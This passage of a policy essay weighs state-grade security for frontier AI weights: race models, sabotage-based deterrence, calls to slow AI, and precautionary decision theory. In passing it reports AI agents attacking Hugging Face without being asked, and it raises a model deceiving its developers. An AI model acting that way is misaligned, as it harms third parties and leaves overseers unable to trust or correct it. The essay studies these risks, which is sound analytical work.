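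Most of the secrecy in these cases therefore comes from competition, not weight security. Outside review arrangements are weaker for biology than for AI research. SecureBio, the nonprofit reviewing the chemical and biological part of Anthropic's August risk report, has only the lowest of three tiers of access and needs the company's approval to publish. Anthropic says it will consider expanding SecureBio's rights after the review. The biological argument for guarding weights depends heavily on Anthropic's own judgement of what its models can do, so an evaluator that could publish without permission would be especially useful here.

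State-grade security would put these arrangements under more strain. METR's staff could still work inside an SL5 facility if the company vetted them, and they might see more there than any outsider sees now. But their right to dispute a redaction in public depends on a contract with a private company. If government vetting or shared intelligence led to some of the evidence being classified, Anthropic could no longer permit its release, and an evaluator who disclosed too much could face prosecution rather than a claim for breach of contract. A company planning to ask the state for help could reduce this danger by agreeing in advance that test results, incidents and evaluators' conclusions stay unclassified unless an agency gives a specific reason to withhold them.

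## Would state-grade security make races worse or calmer?

A company or country that fears losing a race to build stronger AI has a reason to skip safety work. State-grade security could increase or reduce that pressure. It makes winning more valuable, so rivals may hurry more. It also makes a lead last longer, so the leader can slow down and still stay ahead. No frontier developer has state-grade security, so nobody has observed how it affects a race. The evidence consists of arguments, simple mathematical models and the way governments have reacted to calls for a slowdown.

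### Why rivals might run harder

Suppose two countries are racing to build an AI system that would give its owner a decisive military advantage. If the loser can steal the winner's weights a month later, the winner has the system to itself for only a month, and the loser has little to fear. If theft is impossible, the winner keeps its advantage. Security therefore makes winning better and losing worse, which gives both countries more reason to hurry.

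The effect may be small. A government that already expects the winner to take everything can hardly race much harder. The blogger Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, reports that President Trump rejected a slowdown in September 2026, saying "whoever wins AI wins". Security also doesn't change what a rival expects to gain or lose if its spies expect to get past the defences anyway.

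Security may also frighten a rival that can no longer see what the leader is doing. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, give the Manhattan Project as an example. The physicist Edward Teller worried that a nuclear reaction might ignite the atmosphere, and privately urged the American government to wait for more calculations. The government went ahead, partly because it did not know how far Germany had got. Einstein later said he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known Germany would fail to build one.

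Securing a model's weights need not leave rivals ignorant of its capabilities, because the company can still publish what the model can do. But rivals may not trust what the company publishes, and they cannot tell whether it built an air gap because it feared a biological attack or because it wanted to keep a military advantage.

Rivals may also look for ways around the barrier. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* argued in June 2026 that every American move to protect its lead gives rivals another reason to work around it. One example is the Tokyo company Sakana AI, whose product switches between publicly available models. Sakana claims the product performs as well as Anthropic's Mythos without the risk of export controls. The article mostly describes limits on access and distillation, so it is weak evidence about the effects of guarding weights, but it does suggest that countries shut out of the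 best models will invest in alternatives.

### Why a secure lead might calm the race

Stein-Perlman, the critic of OpenAI's framework, argues on his site AI Lab Watch that a developer whose models greatly speed up AI research cannot give safety much priority if others can steal those models immediately, because a less careful rival would overtake it.

Leopold Aschenbrenner makes the same argument about countries. He thinks an American lead of one or two years would leave a reasonable margin for making very powerful AI safe, while a lead of one or two months would leave none. He also expects China to be able to build more computing capacity and to take fewer precautions, so China might win even if a theft only brought the two countries level.

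*Safety Not Guaranteed*, a theoretical study of when states deploy technologies before learning to make them safe, supports part of this argument. When two rivals are only moderately hostile, or the one behind is fairly weak, the one behind waits until it has caught up before using a dangerous technology. Stealing weights is a quick way to catch up. Under those conditions, preventing the theft would also keep a second country from using the technology before it was safe.

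However, a company that adopts strong security alone may lose ground to other companies in its own country. Stein-Perlman expects SL5 to slow development, so he thinks companies need to adopt it together. Aschenbrenner calls this a tragedy of the commons. A 10 per cent slowdown might hurt one company against its competitors, but if every American company accepted it, he argues, the country would keep most of its speed and stop losing the results to theft.

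Companies cannot easily coordinate on security on their own. Stein-Perlman points out that a company has no simple way to prove how secure it is, so each will suspect the others of cutting corners. A law could fix this within one country if inspectors checked that companies obeyed it.

### A six-month lead

Security affects both the lead and the prize, as an invented example shows. A leader is six months ahead of its rival, and a theft would wipe out that lead and give the rival half of the prize for winning. State-grade security cuts the chance of theft from 50 per cent to 10 per cent.

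| | Weaker security | State-grade security |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of theft | 50% | 10% |
| Expected usable lead | 3.0 months | 5.4 months |
| Winner's expected share of the prize | 75% | 95% |
| Loser's expected share of the prize | 25% | 5% |

The usable lead is six months multiplied by the chance that nobody steals the weights. The winner's expected prize rises by about 27 per cent. The incentive to win may rise by more, because a competitor cares about the difference between winning and losing. That difference grows by 80 per cent, from 50 to 90 percentage points.

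The outcome depends on how the leader uses the extra 2.4 months. If it finds and fixes its model's faults, the model it releases will be safer. If it trains a stronger model instead, the rival falls further behind and has more to fear, without anyone becoming more careful.

Security can also slow the leader's work enough to use up the extra time. If the new controls slowed the leader by 10 per cent for two years, it would do 21.6 months of work in 24 and lose 2.4 months of its lead. That would leave a lead of 3.6 months, or 3.24 after allowing for the chance of theft, barely more than the 3.0 it had before. The rival would still have as much more to lose. If the rival adopted similar controls and slowed by the same amount, the leader would keep the full gain.

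People who trust the leader to use the time well tend to favour a longer lead. The blogger Scott Alexander wants to keep open "plan C", in which careful companies build very powerful AI as early as they can, work on its safety while they are ahead, and release it just before less careful rivals catch up. *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026) objects that this is functionally the same as the openly nationalist plan to race ahead, since supporters of both believe the good side should accelerate to build such AI first.

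Plan C depends heavily on security, because theft of the model during the safety work would cut that work short. State-grade security therefore makes the plan more workable, but the benefit depends on whether a company with a commercial rival close behind would stop to do the safety work. A company's promise to stop is weak evidence that it would, since the temptation to keep going is strongest when the lead is most valuable.

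### What the race models show

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of a race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus *s*, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

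A team values its own safe win at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's safe win at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. A team does not mind who wins safely when *e* is 0, and considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster when *e* is 1.

Armstrong and colleagues worked out which safety levels the teams would settle on if none of them could do better by changing only its own. They compared what happens when nobody knows any team's capability (not even their own), when each team knows only its own, and when everyone knows everyone's. Their formulas give these chances of disaster for two teams:

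| Race | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | All teams know all capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill matters a lot (μ = 2), full enmity (*e* = 1) | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Skill matters less (μ = 1), half enmity (*e* = 0.5) | 0% | 56% | 42% |

When μ is 1, a team that drops all precautions can make up for the largest possible gap in skill. When μ is 2, it can make up for only half that gap.

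Total ignorance is safest, but companies now know a good deal about their own models, so the useful comparison is between the last two columns. Full knowledge is dangerous when rivals are nearly level, because each will cut corners to get ahead. Under private knowledge, the danger comes from two weak teams, which both take large risks because neither can see that the other is weak too.

Security that also kept spies out would move a race from full knowledge towards private knowledge. In this model, that makes the race safer between bitter enemies in a field where skill matters, and more dangerous between milder rivals who can gain a lot by cutting corners. Armstrong and colleagues add that secrecy can make it harder to build the trust needed for an agreement.

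Emery-Xu and colleagues changed the model to allow for luck. In the earlier version, the team with the best score always wins. In theirs, the chance that state *i* beats state *j* is

P(i wins) = e^(m·kᵢ) / (e^(m·kᵢ) + e^(m·kⱼ))

*k* is a state's capability minus its safety level, and *e* is the mathematical constant 2.718, not enmity. *m* measures how decisive the race is, meaning how surely a small advantage leads to victory. With an advantage of 0.5, a state wins about 62 per cent of the time if *m* is 1, and more than 99 per cent of the time if *m* is 10.

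Researchers found that public knowledge of states' capabilities is safer than private knowledge unless the race is highly decisive. Public knowledge reduces competition when it reveals a wide gap between states, but it is dangerous when it reveals that they are close. The danger outweighs the benefit only in a highly decisive race.

Their result favours openness more than the earlier one, but whether it applies to AI depends on *m*, how decisive the race is. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect a race to be more decisive when the new technology improves on an existing one than when researchers must search for a workable approach. Frontier models have mostly improved by refining a known approach, which suggests a decisive race and some benefit from secrecy. If the next large advance needs a new idea, publishing capabilities would be safer.

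Neither model includes theft, but the earlier one can give a rough idea of how a longer lead trades off against a larger prize. When all capabilities are public, the leading team's safety level is

s = Δ / e

where Δ is its lead over the second team and *s* cannot exceed 1. A long lead lets the leader be careful, while strong enmity pushes it to take risks. Theft reduces both, because a loser who can steal the prize minds losing less.

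In the six-month example, *e* is 1 minus the loser's share of the prize divided by the winner's. State-grade security raises *e* from 0.67 to 0.95, an increase of about 42 per cent, while the expected lead rises by 80 per cent. The leader can therefore adopt about 27 per cent more safety, and the race becomes calmer.

Suppose that a theft would give the rival three-quarters of the prize instead of half, perhaps because it has more computing power to run the stolen model. Security then more than doubles *e*, from 0.40 to 0.92, while the lead still rises by 80 per cent, so the leader's safety level falls by about a fifth. If a thief could expect to do nearly as well as the winner, easy theft would remove much of the reason to race, and good security would restore it. The calculation assumes that capability grows in proportion to the lead in months and that hostility comes only from the prize,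 so it shows what the answer depends on but cannot predict a real race.

Real hostility has other sources, and it may determine whether a large lead is safe. Emery-Xu and colleagues summarise an earlier model by Stafford and others in which a wider gap between rivals lowers the danger when hostility is low and raises it when hostility is high. If hostility between the United States and China is high, this is a problem for anyone who wants the United States to calm the rivalry by getting far ahead.

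### A strategy that needs rivals to get in

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues for protecting weights from terrorists but not from superpowers. It predicts that if one state tried to gain a monopoly on superintelligence (AI far better than people at almost every mental task), its rivals would sabotage the project before it succeeded. The paper calls this *mutual assured AI malfunction*, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction that deterred nuclear war.

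Rivals of a state seeking an AI monopoly could start by spying. Next they could bribe or threaten employees to damage a model, or quietly degrade its training. If that failed, they could launch an open cyberattack on a data centre's cooling or power supply, and finally bomb it. Hendrycks and colleagues list stealing weights among the milder steps, alongside covert sabotage. A state that expects such responses should give up, or at least slow down.

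This deterrence works only if rivals can find out what a project is doing and can credibly threaten it. Hendrycks and colleagues compare strong defences to missile shields, which could have upset the nuclear balance by letting one side attack without fear of retaliation. The United States and the Soviet Union limited such shields by treaty in 1972. Similarly, Hendrycks and colleagues want states to agree not to harden their huge data centres against attack, because even rumours of hardening could persuade a rival that it had to act soon.

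They reject superpower-proof security for other reasons too. Closing every route for spies could take years. They estimate that Chinese nationals make up more than a tenth of researchers in most American AI companies, and that many other researchers would struggle to get a security clearance. Excluding these people would send talent abroad, and companies would have to move everyone else to isolated sites.

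Hendrycks and colleagues do want protection against well-resourced terrorist groups and against insiders who might publish weights for ideological reasons. They worry less about theft by a rival superpower than about the public release of a model that could help make weapons of mass destruction, because terrorists are much more likely than a superpower to use biological weapons. This fits the biological evidence fairly well, since a state already has experts. They also suggest that a company could make thieves hesitate to rely on stolen weights by announcing, truthfully or not, that the weights contain hidden backdoors.

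*Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if AI projects could resist cyberattacks and other sabotage, rivals could deter them only by threatening missile strikes, which would be dangerously unstable. SL5 would go some way towards creating this situation, because it is meant to stop sabotage as well as theft. It would make covert responses harder but leave violent ones possible, so a rival that could no longer secretly disrupt a training run might have to choose between accepting a monopoly and bombing a data centre.

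That is a real objection to SL5 for a project that rivals see as a bid for dominance, but only if one accepts deterrence by sabotage. *Against racing to AGI* also warns that such deterrence risks military escalation and probably could do no more than slow AI progress. A superpower that can steal the weights might also guard its copy badly or pass it on.

Weight security would also leave much of the threat in place. An enclave that stops anyone from copying the weights does not protect the power station that supplies it. Hendrycks and colleagues say that nobody can currently defend data centres above ground against hypersonic missiles. Rivals could learn about a project through agreed inspections instead of breaking in. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI systems might one day inspect a rival's code on site and report only whether it kept to the agreed limits, although they call the idea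 speculative. An SL5 facility that admitted such an inspector could protect its weights and still show its rivals that it was not building what they feared.

### The calls to slow down

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive asked the industry to improve its models more slowly. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued for this because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face without being asked to. He ruled out a complete halt, but thought that "an extra year or two" before models reached critical abilities could greatly reduce the danger if developers spent it on making AI behave as intended.

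Under his plan, companies would first admit embedded evaluators. Companies and governments in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. He wants companies to do all this without giving up the American lead.

Weight security matters to this plan because a rival that can steal the best model gains from a slowdown without joining it. If American developers held back a model for a year of safety work and a foreign state stole it in the second month, that state could spend the remaining ten months improving it. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Amodei asks for stronger protection against model theft, along with chip restrictions and measures against distillation, so that China cannot pull ahead during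 a slowdown.

Theft may not be the main threat to the democracies' lead. In a paper describing two possible futures for 2028, Anthropic argued that a large lead would avoid a destabilising neck-and-neck race. The Decoder reports that Anthropic expected a lead of 12 to 24 months if the United States closed the loopholes in its chip controls and cracked down on distillation. If those loopholes stay open, or open-weight models stay only a few months behind, guarding the weights will extend the lead by much less. Anthropic sells models that would benefit from a wider lead, so its forecast deserves some caution.

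The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* objects that Amodei asks the United States to slow down while widening its lead. It describes a race model from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from AI. The players differ in capability, and their choices also depend on how much the winner gains, how bad losing control of AI would be, and whether the prize exists. Both sides may pause, both may race, or both may want to pause but fear that the other will cheat. In the fourth case, called Subversion, the leader pauses and the laggard races to catch up.

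The newspaper thinks Amodei's plan assumes Subversion. In its account of the model, that case ends when the laggard comes to see a catastrophe as more harmful, not when its supply of chips falls. If the same is true of weights, security would slow the laggard's sprint without persuading it to stop. Sharing information about accidents might persuade it, and a developer can do that while keeping its weights secure.

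China's reaction so far gives little reason to expect a calmer race. Alberto quotes the state-run Global Times, which called Amodei's proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve American dominance. Bauschard's *The Race to What?* (2026) asks how China would react if the United States gained the overwhelming advantage that Amodei wants. State-grade security would help produce that advantage, so Beijing may see it as part of the same plan even if the stated reason is fear of a biological attack.

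Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, went further in November. He proposed legislation with five elements, including speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. He still thinks a halt would be infeasible and undesirable, and wants the United States to keep its export controls while it talks to China. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* objects that Anthropic's attempt to lead by example also draws other companies into the race.

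Security would be more likely to calm a race if binding speed limits restricted what the leader could do with the time that security protects. China would also have to believe that American companies obeyed those limits. The New Indian Express compares the problem with the 1963 test ban treaty, which left out underground nuclear tests because nobody could detect them from a distance. From outside, a data centre training its own successor looks the same as one answering customers' questions, and SL5 would make it even harder for a foreign government to tell them apart. American evaluators could check the limits from inside, but Beijing might not take their word for it and would probably want its own inspectors or a tool it trusted.

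Security could also give the leader something to bargain with. *The IAEA Solution* studies a pact in which the laggard agrees not to pursue one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Such a pact can sometimes hold without an enforcer because both sides gain by keeping it. If the laggard could steal whatever the leader offered, it would have little reason to give anything up. A leader with secure weights could, for example, offer China help with medical models in exchange for a limit on self-improving AI. The offer would have to be generous enough to make up for the greater fear that the same security creates.

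## Can precaution be restated so that it survives the objection?

Sunstein's objection defeats a principle that forbids every plausible danger. Several writers, including Sunstein, have proposed narrower versions that can still recommend something. Weight security meets some of the conditions of these versions easily and others poorly, and the resulting recommendations sometimes differ between SL3, SL4 and SL5.

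### Gardiner's core principle

One narrow version of precaution builds on *maximin*, the rule of choosing the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates why this is a poor general rule. One option yields 7 in the first scenario and 6 in the second, while the alternative yields 15 in the first and 5 in the second. Maximin selects the first option, giving up a possible gain of 8 to avoid a possible loss of 1, even if the second scenario has only a 1 per cent chance.

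The philosopher Stephen Gardiner, in *A core precautionary principle* (2006), allowed maximin only where it makes sense. He drew on conditions suggested by John Rawls, the political philosopher. All four must hold:

1. Nobody knows how likely the outcomes are, or the estimates are extremely insecure.
2. The people deciding care little for anything they might gain beyond the minimum that the cautious option guarantees.
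3. The options that the rule rejects have unacceptable possible outcomes.
4. The outcomes are realistic.

Gardiner's everyday example is insurance. On climate change, he thinks people mostly disagree about whether the conditions for precaution hold, for instance about which outcomes are unacceptable, and the same is true of model weights.

The condition about unknown likelihoods holds for the later steps between theft and attack, since nobody has a usable figure for the chance that a thief with a model would produce a working chemical or biological agent. An epidemic that killed millions would be unacceptable, but whether it is realistic depends on the epidemic. The philosopher Jeroen Hopster says that doom scenarios should reach a minimal level of plausibility before they justify precautions, which another writer calls the "anti-paranoia requirement". Given Anthropic's CB-1 finding, the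 scenario in which a stolen model helps someone make a known weapon passes that test. There is much less evidence that a stolen model could help someone end humanity.

Weight security fails the condition about gains, which requires a guaranteed minimum and the loss only of gains that people care little about. It guarantees no minimum, because the designers of SL5 claim only that it could plausibly stop a determined state, and distillation and open-weight models would remain as other routes to dangerous capabilities. Some of the gains it gives up also matter to people. If security only cost a company some profit, most people would accept the loss to avoid a plague. But it may also sacrifice some safety research, which people want for the same reason they want to avoid the plague.

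The philosopher of science Daniel Steel, in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, states Gardiner's conditions more strictly, requiring that the precaution ensure people avoid the catastrophe, and at minimal cost. No level of weight security meets that standard. Steel also thinks Gardiner's core case is too easy, because almost every decision rule recommends a cheap measure that is certain to prevent a disaster. That agreement gives little guidance once the measure becomes expensive or unreliable. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) criticizes the principle on different grounds, arguing that a handful of practices from navigation together match people's intuitions about precaution better than the principle does, and that nobody can rank those practices as weaker or stronger.

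A supporter could loosen the conditions and let maximin apply when a measure makes catastrophe much less likely at moderate cost. The rule must then allow some trade-off between catastrophic risk and ordinary goods. In *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle*, Stefánsson (2018) proves impossibility results for two plausible formulations of the principle as a decision rule, which illustrate how hard it is to reconcile precaution with any such trade-off.

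### Steel's test of proportionality

Steel has his own repair, which has three parts. A *meta-principle* rules out any way of deciding that lets uncertainty become a reason for inaction against a serious threat. It does not choose between policies, such as a strict and a loose limit on arsenic. The choice comes from a rule with the three familiar blanks of harm, evidence and remedy, which people fill in to suit the case. *Proportionality* then limits how they may fill them in, through two tests:

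- *Consistency:* the version of the rule that justifies a precaution must not also recommend against it.
- *Efficiency:* among the precautions that pass the consistency test, choose the less costly.

The precautionary principle cannot justify an action if no version of the principle can consistently recommend it in the circumstances. Steel's example is a preemptive war such as the American invasion of Iraq in 2003.

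The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes how to apply this. People first choose a safety target and define harm as missing it. They then look for the least demanding standard of evidence that gives a consistent rule. For SL5, suppose that the harm is a catastrophe on the scale of a severe pandemic, whatever causes it. Three possible standards of evidence give these results:

| Evidence that the rule demands | Theft of weights | Side effects of SL5 | Result for SL5 |
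|---|---|---|---|
| Bare possibility | Qualifies | Qualify | The rule recommends it and forbids it |
| Support for the early steps and a plausible account of the rest | Qualifies | Probably qualify | Probably the same contradiction |
| Support for every step | Does not qualify | Do not qualify | The rule recommends nothing |

The middle row is open to argument. Theft is feasible and SL5 would slow research on the strongest models, but nobody has shown that theft or slower research would lead to a catastrophe. Someone who finds a disaster from slower research much less plausible than one from theft could set the standard between the two, and SL5 would pass. They would have to defend that ranking with evidence about both AI accidents and biology.

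SL3 passes more easily, because developers already work under something close to it and no one has described a credible way that finishing SL3 could lead to a catastrophe. SL4 probably passes too if it leaves models connected to their users and researchers, which Bowman expected a version of it could do.

The efficiency test then rules out anything more expensive than SL3 if the feared thief is a terrorist group, because SL3 should stop it. If the feared thief is a state, SL3 is not enough, and the comparison is between SL4, SL5 and measures unrelated to weights, such as checks on DNA orders. But Steel does not accept efficiency as grounds for waiting. A company that put off SL4 each year until it had the results of one more laboratory trial would be using uncertainty as a reason for delay, which his meta-principle forbids.

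Steel's tests improve on a minimum standard of evidence, which does not help when the precaution's own dangers also meet it. They also improve on the philosopher Per Sandin's proposal to judge a precaution only by the danger it addresses. For Sandin, a surgeon who prescribes antibiotics to prevent an infection is taking a precaution in that context, even though heavy use of antibiotics breeds resistant bacteria. Steel replies that nothing justifies leaving resistance out of a decision about prescribing. Similarly, nothing justifies ignoring slower safety research when deciding how to secure weights.

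### Sunstein's own principles

Sunstein accepts a limited form of precaution. *Laws of Fear* includes an anti-catastrophe principle for cases where the worst outcome is extremely bad and nobody can put a sensible probability on it. Regulators may then concentrate on removing the worst case, but they have to count what they lose by removing it and look for an inexpensive way to do it. Sunstein treats maximin, the rule of choosing the option with the least bad worst case, as one consideration to use when the probabilities are unclear.

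The principle fits the theft of a model that could help someone make a new pandemic weapon better than the theft of one that could help with anthrax. An anthrax attack would be terrible, but its harm would be local enough for ordinary cost-benefit analysis. Because the principle also requires counting losses, a regulator could not go straight to SL5. They would first have to estimate how much each security level reduces the worst-case risk, and against theft by a state, moving from SL3 to SL4 may remove much of that risk.

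His other principle is that if a harm cannot be undone, and people expect to learn more about it, they should be willing to pay to keep the ability to prevent it. Investors do something similar when they buy the right to purchase a share later at a fixed price. The theft of weights is clearly irreversible.

Sunstein points out that precautions can be irreversible too. Money spent on a shielded building can't be recovered if the danger turns out to be imaginary. A year of safety research lost to weight security can't be recovered either, and a rival government's decision to speed up its own programme in response is perhaps also irreversible. So his irreversibility principle favours cheap steps that keep choices open over expensive ones that close them.

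### When both choices could end in catastrophe

These repairs all work best when the worst a precaution can do is waste resources. The political philosopher Catriona McKinnon makes such an argument about climate change, summarised in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, by comparing two mistakes. "Unnecessary Expenditure" means paying for precautions that turn out not to matter, and "Methane Nightmare" means doing without them and making the planet barely habitable. She thinks it unjust to risk the nightmare to avoid the waste, even if nobody knows how likely either one is.

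The comparison with weight security fails if security could itself cause a catastrophe. SL5 might delay the discovery that a powerful model is deceiving its developers, or convince a rival that it must race or attack. The worst case would then be catastrophic with or without SL5, so a rule based only on worst cases could not settle whether to adopt it. People would have to judge which catastrophe is more likely, a judgment the rule was meant to avoid.

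Some philosophers try to break the tie by ranking duties. They hold that the duty not to cause harm outweighs the duty to do good, so harm from a risky activity counts for more than the benefits people forgo by restricting it. Steel replies that regulating is also an action, so a government that harms people by regulating breaks the duty not to cause harm. A developer faces a similar problem. Because it made the model, it would share responsibility for a disaster that followed a theft, and also for one that happened because its researchers worked too slowly to keep the model under control.

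A better reply questions whether the risks of acting and of not acting are evenly balanced. Alan Randall, who wrote a book on precaution and risk management, accuses Sunstein of assuming that they usually are. The historical cases that defenders of precaution cite, such as asbestos, suggest that they often are not, and that waiting did more damage. However, researchers chose those cases because early warnings had been ignored, so they are a reason to avoid complacency but cannot show whether the same is true of a new kind of security. Randall also accepts that a precaution should not leave the overall threat higher than before.

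For model weights, the balance between the risk of theft and the risks created by security probably depends on the security level. SL3 has small side effects, so the risk of catastrophe comes almost entirely from theft. SL5 has large side effects, but no one has measured them. A company can learn more about them before it commits to SL5 if it starts early enough.

### Preparing now and deciding later

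The SL5 Task Force takes roughly this approach. Its aim, which Thiergart and colleagues call "optionality", is for laboratories to start the slow parts of SL5 now so that they could activate it within six months of choosing to. It does not ask them to adopt SL5 today.

Those slow parts differ in how much they commit a company. Asking chip suppliers for better protection and choosing a suitable site cost little. Building the shielded rooms costs a great deal, and the company loses most of that money if it never uses them. Which part of the American building directive applies depends on what the company fears. Protecting against theft of weights and encryption keys requires one set of measures, and protecting against sabotage or the theft of research ideas requires more. A company worried only about someone stealing weights to make a biological weapon could prepare for the smaller set.

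Some preparation would also produce evidence. In Randall's version of the principle, a remedy should both protect people and reveal more about the threat and how well the remedy works. The more people are likely to learn from a remedy, the less evidence they need before starting it. A developer could put one model in a trial enclave for a few months and measure how much this slowed interpretability work. That would replace guesses about SL5's side effects on research with a measurement.

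Economists call the benefit of keeping a choice open *option value*. Kim Kaivanto (2025), in *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle*, traces the idea to Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher's 1974 study of whether to develop wilderness. A society can build on wilderness later but cannot restore it after building, so the chance of learning that the wilderness is valuable is a reason to wait.

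A later result by Christian Gollier and others, which Kaivanto also describes, extends this to harms that accumulate. Greater scientific uncertainty can justify stricter early limits, but only under certain assumptions about people's preferences. One is that their *absolute prudence* (how strongly uncertainty makes them save) is at least twice their *absolute risk aversion* (how much they dislike gambles). In the simplest textbook model, this holds only if risk aversion is fairly mild. So uncertainty combined with irreversibility does not always favour more caution.

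For model weights, it is not obvious which choice preserves more options. Poor security may allow an irreversible theft, but moving every model into an enclave may also lose research time that can't be recovered. Preparing stricter security without activating it avoids most of both losses, but leaves the weights exposed in the meantime.

### A two-year decision

An example with invented figures shows when preparing is worth it. The figures are percentage points of yearly risk of a catastrophe of any kind.

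A developer does not know whether theft of its weights is dangerous. There is a one-in-three chance that theft adds 0.3 points to the yearly risk, and a two-in-three chance that it adds nothing. State-grade security removes 60 per cent of whatever risk there is. Its side effects, from slower safety research, secrecy and racing together, add 0.08 a year. The developer can do one of three things:

- It can do nothing, which scores zero.
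- It can act at once and keep the security for two years.
- It can prepare, which adds a total of 0.005 through diverted effort, then learn the truth after a year and switch the security on only if the risk is real.

A positive score means less total risk than doing nothing. Security prevents 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18 points a year if the danger is real, so on average it prevents a third of that, or 0.06. Acting at once scores

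2 × (0.06 − 0.08) = −0.04

Preparing pays off only in the second year, and only if the danger is real:

⅓ × (0.18 − 0.08) − 0.005 ≈ +0.028

The table shows how the averages arise.

| Choice | Score if the danger is real | Score if it is not | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Act at once | +0.20 | −0.16 | −0.04 |
| Prepare, then decide | +0.095 | −0.005 | about +0.028 |

Preparing wins because the developer avoids the side effects in the two cases out of three where there was nothing to protect against. But that advantage shrinks if the side effects are small. If they add only 0.03 a year, acting at once scores

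2 × (0.06 − 0.03) = +0.06

and preparing scores

⅓ × (0.18 − 0.03) − 0.005 = +0.045

Delay now does more harm than it prevents. With the other figures unchanged, acting at once and delaying are equally good when side effects add about 0.039 a year. If the developer could also drop the security after a year on learning that it was unnecessary, acting at once would be better for side effects of up to 0.065 a year. Security that is easy to remove is therefore worth adopting on weaker evidence than security that is hard to remove. A company can lift the strictest access rules within weeks, but it cannot easily reunite researchers it has split between sealed sites.

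The example flatters both choices. No developer can switch on SL5 today, so for now "acting at once" can only mean the strongest measures already available. The Task Force's plan also allows up to six months for activation. If the security covered only half of the second year, preparing would score

½ × ⅓ × 0.10 − 0.005 ≈ +0.012

That is still positive. A developer that had prepared nothing would probably get no benefit within the two years, because the buildings and chips would not exist.

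Learning the truth is the more generous assumption. Suppose that the developer relies on a test that detects a real danger 36 per cent of the time, which was the Cambridge trial's chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and that it gives a false alarm 5 per cent of the time. The score then falls to

0.36 × ⅓ × 0.10 − 0.05 × ⅔ × 0.08 − 0.005 ≈ +0.004

Most of the value of waiting is gone, because the test usually misses the danger and the developer leaves the weights exposed. A developer that chooses to prepare has to pay for better research into uplift as well as for sites and chips. Otherwise it will have an option but no good way of knowing when to use it.

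Different decision rules favor different options on the same figures. Maximin picks the option with the least bad worst total. If the danger is real, two years of theft risk add 0.60 points when the developer does nothing, 0.505 when it prepares and 0.40 when it acts at once, so maximin favors acting at once. *Minimax regret* picks the option with the smallest maximum shortfall from the best choice in hindsight. That shortfall is 0.20 for doing nothing, 0.16 for acting at once and 0.105 for preparing, so minimax regret favors preparing. Steel warns that a single principle cannot include both rules, because they can disagree, as they do here.

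The maximin choice also changes once the side effects are uncertain. If nobody can rule out that they add 0.20 a year, the worst case of acting at once is 2 × (0.12 + 0.20) = 0.64 points. That is worse than the 0.60 for doing nothing, so doing nothing becomes the maximin choice. The choice therefore depends on how bad a side effect someone is willing to imagine.

A more moderate approach gives extra weight to bad outcomes without looking only at them. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) shows how to modify the arguments for worst-case reasoning to support this approach. It argues that precaution is better based on *risk-avoidance* (caution about bad outcomes as such) than on *ambiguity-aversion* (a dislike of unknown odds). In the original example, with side effects of 0.08, someone would have to give the dangerous case about 60 per cent of the weight, instead of its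 one-third probability, for acting at once to beat preparing. This takes a lot of extra caution, but it doesn't require treating the danger as certain.

### Kaivanto's "wait and monitor" zone

In the example, the developer knows the odds and the evidence arrives on schedule. Kaivanto, an economist at Lancaster University, offers a method for making decisions when the evidence is weak and may stay weak. He uses signal detection theory, which engineers developed to decide whether a noisy reading comes from a real object.

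A decision-maker can make two mistakes, restricting something harmless or allowing something harmful. Kaivanto compares their costs, each multiplied by its probability:

K = [P(harmless) × cost of restricting it needlessly] / [P(harmful) × cost of failing to restrict it]

If K is very small, the best policy is to restrict the activity at once, whatever the next study finds. This is his red light, which he identifies with the weak precautionary principle. If K is very large, the best policy is to allow the activity at once, a green light. Values in between fall in an amber zone, where the best policy is to "wait-and-monitor" and decide based on the evidence.

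A precaution's side effects enter directly into both costs. They make needless restriction more expensive, and they reduce what a justified restriction achieves. In the two-year example, guarding harmless weights costs 0.08 a year, and failing to guard dangerous ones costs 0.18 − 0.08 = 0.10. That gives

K = (⅔ × 0.08) / (⅓ × 0.10) = 1.6

With side effects of 0.03, K falls to (⅔ × 0.03) / (⅓ × 0.15) = 0.4.

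The width of the amber zone depends on how well current science can tell harmful cases from harmless ones. Kaivanto measures this by *d′*, the gap between the average results in the two cases, in standard deviations. If *d′* is zero, studies are no better than a coin toss and there is no amber zone, so the decision-maker should restrict whenever K is below 1 and allow whenever it is above 1. In one of Kaivanto's illustrations the evidence is poor, with *d′* at 0.2, and his formulas give an amber zone from about K = 0.57 to 1.75. The example with small side effects (K = 0.4) is then red, and the one with large side effects (K = 1.6) stays just inside amber. If *d′* rises to 1, the zone runs from about 0.04 to 23, and both examples are amber.

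So waiting makes sense only when research can distinguish the possibilities. Poor evidence alone does not justify delay. It does not always favour security either, since with no useful evidence a K of 1.6 would favour leaving the weights as they are.

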